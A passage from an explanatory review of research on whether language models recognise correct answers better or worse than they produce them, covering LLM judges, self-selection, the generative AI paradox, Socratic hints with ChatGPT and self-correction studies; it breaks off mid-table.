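When an answer can be any text, k is so large that two wrong answers almost never match. F is then close to zero and the formula becomes AUC = (1 + c) / 2.

| Competence | Possible answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
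| 0.3 | 4 | 30% | 23% | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 70% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | Any text | 30% | 0% | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | Any text | 70% | 0% | 0.85 |

With four possible answers, a judge that solves 30% of the questions is barely better than a coin toss. Its verdicts are useful only if it solves more than 1/k of the questions, which is the success rate of guessing among k possible answers.

Even that may not be enough if the judge and solver tend to make the same mistakes. If the judge's competence is 0.3 but it shares the solver's wrong answer 40% of the time, its AUC is (1 + 0.3 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.45, worse than chance. Models trained on similar data are likely to share errors, so Chen and colleagues treat their formula as an upper limit.

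### What re-solving can't explain

A judge that follows these rules never accepts a correct answer that it didn't reach itself. If a model can answer only a tenth of a group of open questions correctly, re-solving would let it accept only a tenth of the correct answers to them, so its balanced recognition accuracy would be at most 55%. If it actually scores 80% on those questions, it must be doing something more than re-solving. It might recognise a familiar pairing of names, find an easy test that the answer has to pass, or use the candidate as a hint.

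If a model checks an open answer by solving the question again, its recognition accuracy, corrected for chance, should equal its production accuracy. Most of the averages in Davidson and colleagues' tests on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers fit this prediction, but GPT 5.4's recognition was better than predicted for basketball games from around 2013. It produced about half of the scores, so re-solving would limit its balanced recognition accuracy to about 75%. It reached 84%, which suggests that seeing the right score helped it.

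### Tests of the re-solving model

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a system that improves an AI agent by rewriting its instructions. The system normally keeps a change only if the agent then gives more correct answers, according to an answer key. The researchers had judges score the agent's answers without the key, and at first the scores didn't affect which changes the system kept. The agent ran on Claude Haiku, and the judges were Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The researchers measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions alone.

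| Questions | Judge | Competence | Predicted upper limit for AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Facts, open answers | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Facts, open answers | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

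Four of the five results stayed below the limit. Haiku judged the factual answers less well than Sonnet did, even though it was better at answering the questions. Haiku had written those answers itself, so it may have made the same mistakes when judging them.

Haiku exceeded the limit on the science questions, and Chen and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is that Haiku may have scored well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. The agent answered each science question only once, so the researchers had to compare correct answers to some questions with wrong answers to others. On the factual questions, comparing across questions in this way raised Sonnet's AUC from 0.735 to 0.855. The other explanation is that access to the agent's answer and reasoning made Haiku better at solving the question than it was alone, in which case it was doing more than re-solving the question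 independently.

These tests support the model only modestly. A bad judge will stay below an upper limit however it reaches its verdicts, and the one result above the limit has two possible explanations that are consistent with the model.

Stronger evidence comes from judges whose performance changed with their competence. DeepSeek-V4-flash answered 73% of the science questions correctly and had an AUC of 0.76 as a judge. On the mathematics questions, it answered 8% correctly and had an AUC of 0.31, though three-quarters of its attempts had ended without an answer. Three small models from different developers also judged the mathematics answers poorly and did better on the factual ones. Two of these, DeepSeek-8B and Qwen-7B, reached 0.75 and 0.77 on the factual answers, although the formula would limit them to about 0.67. The excess could again come from comparing answers to different questions.

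Competence is also hard to measure. Sonnet scored 84.0% on the science questions counting only attempts that ended in an answer, and 62.6% counting unfinished attempts as failures. The first figure is too favourable, because models tend to run out of room on questions they can't solve. On similar questions that the judge was less likely to have seen in training, Sonnet scored 54.7%.

In a small final experiment, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which changes to keep. A judge whose AUC on factual answers was clearly above chance never kept a harmful change, but it rejected 44% of the useful ones. Judges that were not clearly better than chance kept a third of the harmful changes on factual questions and half of those on mathematics. The researchers ran each condition only two or three times, so they treat the results as preliminary.

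Chen and colleagues limit the model to questions with a single correct answer, judged without outside evidence or a list of criteria. They don't claim that checking is always as hard as solving, and they say the model underestimates a judge that can make an easy local check, such as testing the units of an answer or one step of a supplied proof.

### Hard problems and convincing mistakes

A checker can check a full solution step by step, but models don't always do this. In *Variation in Verification*, 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's full solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

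As problems got harder, checkers rejected more of the correct solutions, but their success at spotting wrong ones showed no clear trend. In sample transcripts, checkers often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one they were given, which likely explains the extra rejections. On a hard problem, the checker's own solution is more likely to be wrong, so it rejects a correct solution that differs from its own. This is close to Chen and colleagues' model, even though the checker could have gone through the supplied solution line by line.

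How often a model spotted errors depended most on the strength of the solver. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced recognition accuracy would have been only 58.5%. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easy to see. Strong solvers might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the later steps looked sound.

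Stronger checkers were better overall, but how much their strength helped depended on the problem:

| Difficulty | Effect of a stronger checker |
|---|---|
| Hard | Little improvement. On mathematics, balanced recognition accuracy levelled off at around 65%. |
| Medium | Steady improvement as the checker's own success at solving rose |
| Easy | Steady improvement at first. Among the best solvers, small differences in solving went with large differences in checking. |

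On hard reasoning problems, the checkers did worse than chance. Two versions of Qwen3 that generate long reasoning before giving a verdict also accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and had more trouble spotting strong solvers' mistakes. Unlike the other models, they got better at spotting errors as problems became easier.

A checker is most useful when the problem is within its ability and the solver makes obvious mistakes. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering solutions with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. A strong model that checks its own work has to find a strong solver's mistakes, which are the hardest to detect.

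### Why the gap moves as models improve

Models in 2026 can solve many of the problems that researchers once used to show the gap between checking a solution and finding one. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model without a verifier would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. *TinyGSM* (2023) described a model with 1.3 billion parameters that solved 68.2% after training on examples written by GPT-3.5, and 81.5% with a trained verifier.

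By late 2026, AI was solving famous open problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". Basu and Sabin report that in November an Anthropic mathematician published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude's help.

In *Mind the Gap*, the gap on small Sudoku puzzles appeared only in the largest models. It would disappear again in even better models, because a model that solves nearly all the puzzles leaves almost no failures to examine, and finding a gap would require harder puzzles. A result from 2021 or 2024 can therefore show that a gap existed for a certain model and level of difficulty, but a current model may have its gap on much harder problems.

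## Can a model produce what it cannot recognise?

A model can sometimes solve a problem but misjudge someone else's answer to it, which is the reverse of recognising an answer it cannot produce. The best-known claim of this kind is easy to misread because it compares models with people. Later experiments compare a model's production with its own recognition. Some find production stronger and others find recognition stronger, partly because some examine questions the model got right and others examine questions it got wrong.

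### The generative AI paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed that generative models can learn to produce expert-like work without understanding it, whereas people nearly always need a basic understanding first. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two ways.

The selective test covered 13 language datasets, including dialogues, summaries and common-sense questions. The models wrote a response to each task, and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. The models and the workers then had to pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing responses but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on seven.

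More plausible wrong answers lowered the models' accuracy far more than people's. When GPT-4 had to choose a summary of an article, it was right every time if the wrong summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. With five options or fewer, random guessing would be right more often than that, so GPT-4 may have been biased towards the wrong summaries.

In the interrogative test, the models answered questions about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three people building a house spent years "sketching designs" before one of them sketched the final design. GPT-4 answered "one" when asked how many designs the story mentioned. Both models often made such mistakes, and people who read the same texts did better. West and colleagues assumed that people would do even better on texts they had written themselves, but didn't test this.

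### Worse than a person is not the same as worse than itself

West and colleagues define their hypothesis with a production score g and an understanding score u. It holds for a task if

g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a person who produces as well as the model should understand clearly better than it does. The formula never compares the model's production with its own understanding.

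Suppose a person and a model each write acceptable answers to 60% of a set of questions. Given four options, the person picks the right answer 95% of the time and the model 80%. The person's 15-point lead is consistent with the hypothesis. Yet the model still recognises answers better than it produces them, since its recognition score is about 73% after correcting for chance, compared with 60% for writing answers.

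The paper's own image experiments had a similar result. The image generator Midjourney was less accurate at drawing pictures from captions than separate models, such as CLIP, were at choosing which picture matched a caption. West and colleagues still counted this as support for the paradox, because people chose better than the models and presumably couldn't draw as well as Midjourney. *GENIUS* (2026), a test of newer image models, describes a "know-but-cannot-draw" problem, in which the models often answered questions about what a picture should contain but then failed to draw it.

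Comparing GPT-4's own two scores would also be difficult, because many different summaries of an article are acceptable, while only one option in the selective test counts as correct.

*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a later pilot study of a training method, cites the paradox in support of the opposite claim, that models recognise valid reasoning better than they produce it.

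### Problems that a model solves but misjudges

A more direct test has the same model solve problems and judge answers to them. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 open models on samples from MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. As judges, the models had to pick the better of two answers to each problem. Depending on the model, they picked the wrong one for 13.9% to 37.3% of the problems they had solved. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

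In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting the values gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly. When used as a judge, however, it chose an answer that had halved the 4 instead of doubling it, giving the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. Its output also included the criticism that the correct answer did not follow from the transformation.

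The table shows averages over the three tests for four of the models. DeepSeek trained the two "R1-Distill" models on the output of its reasoning model, R1.

| Model | Problems solved | Pairs judged correctly | After chance correction | Solved problems misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 29.0% |
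| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 58.8% | 16.0% |

After correcting for guessing, all four models were better at solving problems than at judging answers. Guessing may also have raised the solving scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are normally multiple-choice tests. But the gap remains on MATH, where answers are open-ended. Qwen2.5-7B solved 66.0% of those problems and judged 66.8% of the pairs correctly, or 33.6% after the correction.

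The share of solved problems that a model misjudges can't establish the direction of the gap by itself. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the published rates imply roughly this breakdown of every 100 problems:

| | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 44 | 22 |
| Not solved | 23 | 11 |

The model misjudged a third of the problems it had solved and recognised the right answer to two-thirds of those it had not. Either figure could mislead if reported alone, and guessing accounts for much of both. The model judged about equally well whether or not it had solved the problem, so it seems to have made almost no use of its problem-solving ability when judging.

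The judges were much more accurate when given the correct answer, which supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's average judging accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.6%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 66.7% to 94.5%. The larger model could nearly always tell which response was right once it had the correct answer, but it often failed to work out that answer itself while judging.

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before judging, and rewarded it for both a correct solution and a correct verdict. Among the problems it solved, the share it misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced that share to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%.

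A model that gets better at solving problems doesn't automatically get better at judging answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to solve problems brought no corresponding improvement in checking its own answers, although training it to check did improve its solving. However, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) found a strong correlation across models between how well they solve mathematics or coding problems and how well they find errors in solutions to them. GPT-4o was an exception, as it found errors better than its solving ability would suggest.

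### Choosing the best of eight answers

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models answer each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times and then select one of their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct one for only 41.9%. Its selections recovered 36% of the possible improvement.

These figures imply a starting point. If b is the model's average accuracy with a single answer, then

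(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36

which gives b ≈ 34.7%. A single answer would thus solve about 30 of the 86 problems, and selection raised this to 36. A perfect judge would have reached 47. Selecting its own answers helped the model, but for 11 problems it passed over a correct answer and chose a wrong one.

Jain describes this as generation outpacing self-selection. But the 54.7% is a pass@8 score, which is a much easier standard than answering correctly once, because only one of eight attempts has to succeed. To benefit, a user would need to know which answer was correct. A perfect judge choosing among the eight answers would score 54.7%, and any imperfect judge would score lower. The 34.7% for a single answer is the fairer measure of production.

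On the 47 problems with at least one correct answer, picking at random would succeed about 63% of the time, while the model succeeded 77% of the time, which is 36% of the way from random to perfect selection. The recovery figure is therefore also the model's selection accuracy corrected for chance. It shows that the model has a real but limited ability to recognise correct answers.

Jain also concludes that the shortfall grows as models improve, because the stronger of two models had the larger absolute gap. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and *Blind Spots* suggests the opposite. On its easier set of command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B raised its success rate from 42.0% to 54.2% by choosing among 32 of its own attempts, while perfect selection would have reached 85.0%. It therefore recovered 28% of the possible improvement, whereas the much larger GLM-5.2 recovered 74% by choosing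 among its own attempts. GLM-5.2 fell about 5 points short of perfect selection, and Qwen3.5-9B fell 31 points short. On the harder set, GLM-5.2 recovered 52% of the possible improvement and Qwen3.5-9B recovered 41%. However, the logs of these tasks include error messages and command output, which may give a judge more evidence than a mathematics solution does.

Acceptance bias can make selection almost useless. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. GLM-5.2 found the successful attempt among the same 32.

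Models also seem especially prone to accept their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with wrong answers that six models had given to questions about medical images. Models judged the answers without knowing who had written them, and were more likely to accept an error if they had made it themselves. The analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each model's errors were. Where an error appears may matter too. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models reliably correct errors in text from an outside source but fail to correct errors in their own output.

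Another model can be a better judge, but only if it is strong enough. In Jain's experiment on 86 problems, having a stronger model choose the answers solved only three more problems than self-selection (3.5 percentage points), and having a weaker model choose solved two fewer (2.3 points). Self-checking may not help small models. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on GSM8K, and a simple self-check didn't improve the results of any of them.

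### Writing in the style of the past

Gaps in writing and style are harder to measure because there is no answer key. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses real historical texts instead. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, and each question specifies whose point of view the answer should reflect.

One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. The answer should resemble what Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, might have written in 1922. In his book, Basu credited Indians with introducing Western education and pointed out that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong options, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay.

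For questions that asked for a passage of prose, verse or dialogue, a judge model compared each answer with authentic passages and with distractors. On a scale where the average authentic passage scores 90, GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26.0. Even the best models tended to overdo period style, with too many "thees and thous" and exaggeratedly pious female characters.

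Underwood and colleagues tested recognition by showing each model its own answers that had scored below 50, each alongside the authentic answer. The reasoning models chose the authentic answer 71–84% of the time.

It may be tempting to subtract 71.7 from 84 and report a gap of about 12 points, but the two figures measure different things:

- The writing score covers all the writing questions, while the recognition test used only answers that had scored badly.
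- Guessing would score 50% on the recognition test, so 71–84% becomes 42–68% after chance correction.
- A writing score of 71.7 doesn't mean that 71.7% of the answers were correct. It also depends on the researchers' decision to place authentic passages at 90. Without that decision, they would have scored somewhere between 33 and 65.

The recognition result is still informative because it comes from questions the models had answered badly. The models could often tell that an authentic passage was better than their own poor attempt. However, the judge model had already scored those attempts poorly, so these choices were probably easier than a random sample would have been.

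The models may also have chosen the passage that sounded more human, without recognising which one suited the period. In an informal experiment, Claude Opus 5 correctly picked out a machine-written sentence about sleeves from a set that included genuine text from an American ladies' magazine of 1871. It gave one historical reason, that a real fashion writer would have named a fabric or a type of sleeve. But it also cited a vague closing compliment as typical of language models, and that clue would work for any period. As with multiple-choice shortcuts, a model could then choose correctly without the ability the question is meant to test. Comparing each poor answer with human writing from the wrong decade would help to separate recognising the period from recognising human writing.

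### Did reasoning change the balance?

Underwood and colleagues note that their result seems to conflict with the generative AI paradox. They suggest that imitating the past may be unusually hard to do and easy to criticise, or that reasoning models may have changed how production compares with recognition.

The two results are compatible, because West and colleagues compared models with people, whereas *Chronologic* didn't measure human performance. A reasoning model could recognise its own poor imitations and still be a worse judge of historical writing than a person who writes it as well as the model does. The tasks also differ, and reasoning models differ from the 2023 models in size and training data as well as in how they reason.

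*S2J* allows a closer comparison, but its results are mixed. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 17 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B at solving problems and, after chance correction, 25 points higher at judging answers, so the reverse gap narrowed. But between the two 7B models, solving improved by 19 points and judging by only 8, so the gap widened. Neither reasoning model judged better than it solved. A stronger test would give one model the same questions with thinking on and off, and measure both production and recognition each time.

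### When each direction appears

A model is more likely to recognise an answer it can't produce when the candidate answer contains information it can use. A name may strengthen a half-learned association, the model can check a completed Sudoku grid row by row, and a clumsy imitation may contain obvious flaws. Recognition also looks better when the wrong options are easy to rule out.

A model is more likely to produce answers better than it recognises them when it has a well-practised way of finding the answer but doesn't use it while judging. Examples are the problem about f(8) and the small models that added single digits better than they checked sums. Convincing wrong answers also make judging harder, especially if the model tends to make the same mistakes. Production is also more likely to be ahead in open-ended tasks, where a model can write any of many good answers but, when judging,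 has to pick the one that the test counts as correct.

These conditions fit the experiments but don't fully explain them. Davidson and colleagues argue that the paradox and the factual gap involve different kinds of task and may have different causes. They consider it an open question when and why the direction changes.

A model can also be unable to either recognise or produce valid reasoning. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 51 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The results met none of the criteria the researchers had set in advance for showing that the model recognised valid reasoning better than it produced it.

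## How does a conversation bring out answers that a single question does not?

A follow-up message always gives the model another attempt, and it may also put part of the answer into the input. Any turn that makes the answer easier to produce is a conversational scaffold. The more of the answer the scaffold contains, the less a correct reply shows about what the model could have done alone.

### From "try again" to the answer itself

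A square has sides of 2 and an area of 4, and the task is to draw a square with twice the area. The solution is to use the diagonal of the old square as the side of the new one. The diagonal cuts the old square into two triangles, each with an area of 2, and four such triangles form a square with an area of 8.

Suppose a model wrongly answers that the new sides should be twice as long. A user could reply in any of these ways, listed roughly by how much of the answer each one reveals.

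| Reply | What it adds to the input | What a correct answer would then show |
|---|---|---|
| Request to try again: "Please try again." | A suggestion that the first answer was wrong | The model can reach the answer in another attempt, perhaps by luck |
| Neutral question: "How could you check that?" | A reason to check, but nothing about squares | The model can find and correct its own mistake |
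| Reminder: "A diagonal cuts a square into two equal triangles." | The fact that matters | The model can use the fact, though it hadn't thought of it |
| Sub-question: "How many of those triangles make an area of 8?" | Part of a plan | The model can carry out a step that the user chose |
| Located error: "Sides of 4 give an area of 16." | What is wrong, and why | The model can repair a mistake it hadn't noticed |
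| List of candidates: "Is the new side twice the old one, one and a half times the old one, or the old diagonal?" | The answer, among distractors | The model can pick the answer, or guess it |
| The answer: "Isn't it the diagonal?" | The whole answer | The model accepts it, through recognition or deference |

Which hint reveals more varies from problem to problem. Here the reminder reveals more than pointing out the error, because it mentions the diagonal. A model told only that 16 is too large still has to find the right length. A list of candidate answers can even do harm, as Wen and colleagues found when they left out the correct one.

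Telling a model its answer is wrong helps much more when few answers are possible. On a question with four options, a model that never repeats a rejected option must be right by its fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject. On an open question, the same feedback rules out only one of countless possible answers. Extra attempts also help without any hint, so to measure a hint's effect, a tester has to compare results with and without it over the same number of attempts.

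### ChatGPT and Plato's square

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written around 385 BCE, Socrates asks an uneducated boy how to double the area of a square. The boy first doubles the sides, and Socrates's questions eventually lead him to the diagonal. Socrates presents this as evidence that learning is recollection, meaning that the boy already had the answer in him and only needed reminding. An obvious objection is that Socrates gives him the answer, since he draws the diagonal and asks whether it cuts the square in half, so the boy only has to agree. The same objection applies to a model that succeeds after a series of leading questions.

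Mathematics education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave ChatGPT-4 a version of this lesson and reported the results in a 2025 journal article, *An exploration into the nature of ChatGPT's mathematical knowledge*. The mathematician Tony Phillips retells the conversation in *Tony's Take October 2025*, an American Mathematical Society column, and the University of Cambridge has published its own account.

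The researchers began with Socrates's opening questions, such as whether ChatGPT knew what a square was. When they reached the problem itself, it answered with algebra, multiplying the sides by √2. They tried to lead it into making the boy's mistake, but it did not. When they complained that its answer was only an approximation, it kept to algebra. It offered the diagonal only after they said they were disappointed that it couldn't give an "elegant and exact" answer. Yet it showed full knowledge of Plato's solution when they asked about it directly.

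The researchers next asked ChatGPT to double the area of a 2 × 3 rectangle without changing its proportions. It again multiplied the sides by √2. They then asked whether "your beautiful solution with the diagonal" could work here too. ChatGPT took this to mean the diagonal of the rectangle, which doesn't work, and wrongly concluded that there was no geometrical solution. One solution is to draw a square on each of two adjacent sides and use the diagonals of those squares as the sides of the new rectangle. They measure 2√2 and 3√2, which gives an area of 12 instead of 6. The researchers taught ChatGPT this method. When they later asked it to double an equilateral triangle, it started with algebra again, but produced a correct geometrical solution after further prompting.

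ChatGPT's first answer about the square was already correct. The diagonal of a square with sides of 2 is exactly 2√2 long, so the algebra and the geometry describe the same square, and √2 is approximate only when written as a decimal. In this part of the conversation, ChatGPT therefore changed its method rather than recovering from a failure. The exchange is still good evidence of recall, because the phrase "elegant and exact" doesn't mention diagonals. The geometrical solution must have come from the model, where it may have ranked behind a more common one.

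Stylianides argues instead that ChatGPT seems to have taken its own approach, because a model that was only recalling would almost certainly have given the classical solution at once. But ChatGPT had surely read a great deal of school algebra too, and could just as easily have recalled that first.

ChatGPT's only clear failure was with the rectangle, and the researchers' hint may have contributed to it. They praised the diagonal, which directed ChatGPT to a feature that does not help with the rectangle. Marco considers the chance that the false claim came from stored knowledge "vanishingly small", and thinks ChatGPT improvised it by extending the earlier discussion. Phillips, in the AMS column, compares the error to a child saying "bringed", but also reads it as a failure to recall the right construction. For the triangle, the answer to Plato's question is closer to "told", because the researchers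 had just supplied the technique and ChatGPT had to adapt it.

Marco and Stylianides suggest that ChatGPT may have something like a zone of proximal development, a term from education for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. They also warn against reading too much into their results. A single conversation with an older model can show that this sequence is possible, but not how often it happens or which prompt made the difference. Finding that out would require repeating the conversation many times and comparing it with new conversations that simply ask for a geometrical construction. A direct request might have produced the diagonal without the Socratic preparation.

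### When the hints come from someone who knows the answer

The main evidence that good hints often fail comes from a much larger experiment. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a problem and, if it was wrong, gave it feedback from GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, where one existed, a full worked solution. It had to explain what had gone wrong or how to reach the answer without revealing it, and a program masked the answer if the feedback included it. The first model then tried again, given all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. This process repeated for up to ten rounds.

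The five models that received feedback were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered mathematics (AIME and MATH), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), exam questions (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA) and two kinds of five-digit multiplication.

Feedback helped, mostly in the first two to four rounds. Every model ended below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated it would reach if it used all the feedback, even though they lowered the estimate where the feedback was poor. The best models finished 15–25% below this ceiling on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME shortfall is roughly five to seven problems. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% when the models had to multiply as if the numbers were hexadecimal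 (base 16).

The scoring was generous because a problem counted as solved once any attempt was correct. The three Llama models also went through the rounds being told only that their answers were wrong, which separates the effect of the hints from that of extra attempts. After the last round, Llama 4 Maverick had solved about 47% of the AIME problems with only this feedback and 73.3% with detailed feedback. On GPQA, it had solved about 86% and 96.5%, respectively.

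That 86% is low, because GPQA questions have four options, and a model that crossed off each rejected option would reach 100% by the fourth attempt without knowing any science. Jiang and colleagues noticed that models often kept returning to the same one or two options even after being told that these were wrong. In these cases, the models didn't use information in the conversation that would have let them find the answer by elimination.

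To find out why problems remained unsolved, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, sort the failures of the two versions of Claude. The table shows the share it attributed to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
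| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME | 100% | 100% |

People who checked a sample agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, but one of the paper's examples of resistance is doubtful. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat varieties. According to the feedback, Scout had focused on a widely known crop and should look for the cereal that came first. Scout chose wheat again. Accounts of the Green Revolution usually start with Borlaug's wheat, so the answer key may be partly at fault.

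The example also shows how hard it is to write a hint for an isolated fact. For trivia and most of the exam questions, the feedback model had only the final answer to work from. It could point to a faulty step in a calculation, but no chain of steps leads to the name of a crop or a band.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the resistance. It didn't depend on how confident the model was in its first answer, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the solution took, and different models got stuck on different questions. Choosing tokens more randomly in each round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried worked better, which suggests repetition was part of the problem, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

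### Asking a model to check its own answer

A request to check an answer gives the model far less information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Some earlier studies reported large improvements from this, but they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The table compares results with and without this use of the answer key on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

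| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, the models changed too many correct answers into wrong ones. The key prevented this, so their scores could only improve. Guessing explains most of GPT-3.5's 14-point gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so two more guesses among the four untried ones would fix half the errors and raise the score to 87.9%.

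Huang and colleagues also compared extra turns of conversation with extra separate answers. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%. In another case, feedback seemed to help, but the feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the original question. When the researchers put those instructions in the first prompt, the model did better on its first attempt (81.8%), and reviewing its answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

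*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the general conclusion, reporting that self-correction works with a neutral review prompt and greedy decoding. But Huang and colleagues had already tried this combination with GPT-4 Turbo, and its score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, then rose to 90.0%. With two other review prompts, it ended at 90.0% and 91.0%, slightly below its first score. The later paper tests only four models and gives no error bars, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

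Reasoning models often review their work before they reply, but this may change fewer answers than it seems to. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in eight models' reasoning with their final answer, and concluded that the first largely determines the final one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer. But a difficult problem could cause both errors, so this doesn't prove that the first step caused the wrong answer. Models can, however, recover from some errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning, and even models without special training in reasoning often corrected them within the same reply. An inserted error may be easier to correct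 than a model's own, because the model may know how to solve the problem.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested self-correction and guided correction on the same 1,000 problems, from fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten points, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 29.5% at the first attempt:

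| Help given | Passed by the fifth turn |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 75.8% |
| The points that the last answer had missed | 94.7% |

GPT-5's score rose from 27.5% to 29.1% when it revised its answers without help, and to 79.0% when it was told which points it had missed. When models received only half of the checklist, they fixed most of the points in that half but struggled with the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but fail to identify what needs correcting.

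However, the checklists revealed a good deal, because models had written most of them from reference answers and a point on the list could contain part of the solution. This may be why feedback worked so much better here than in *Feedback Friction*, where the final answer stayed hidden. The strict pass mark also makes the first answers look worse than they were. Some may have failed only because they left out a point that the question gave no reason to include.

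### When the question arrives in pieces

In the experiments described so far, the model had the full question from the start. In everyday conversations, users often add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting questions into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. They tested 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries, school mathematics and summaries.

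In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. He gains 12 an hour, so it takes him five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and built an explanation around that answer.

Every model did worse on every task when the question came in pieces, and scores fell by 39% on average. The models had several chances in each conversation, which ended successfully as soon as any attempt was correct. Two models were also tested on versions in which the user repeated the information. The scores below are averages for four of the tasks.

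| How the information arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original question in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
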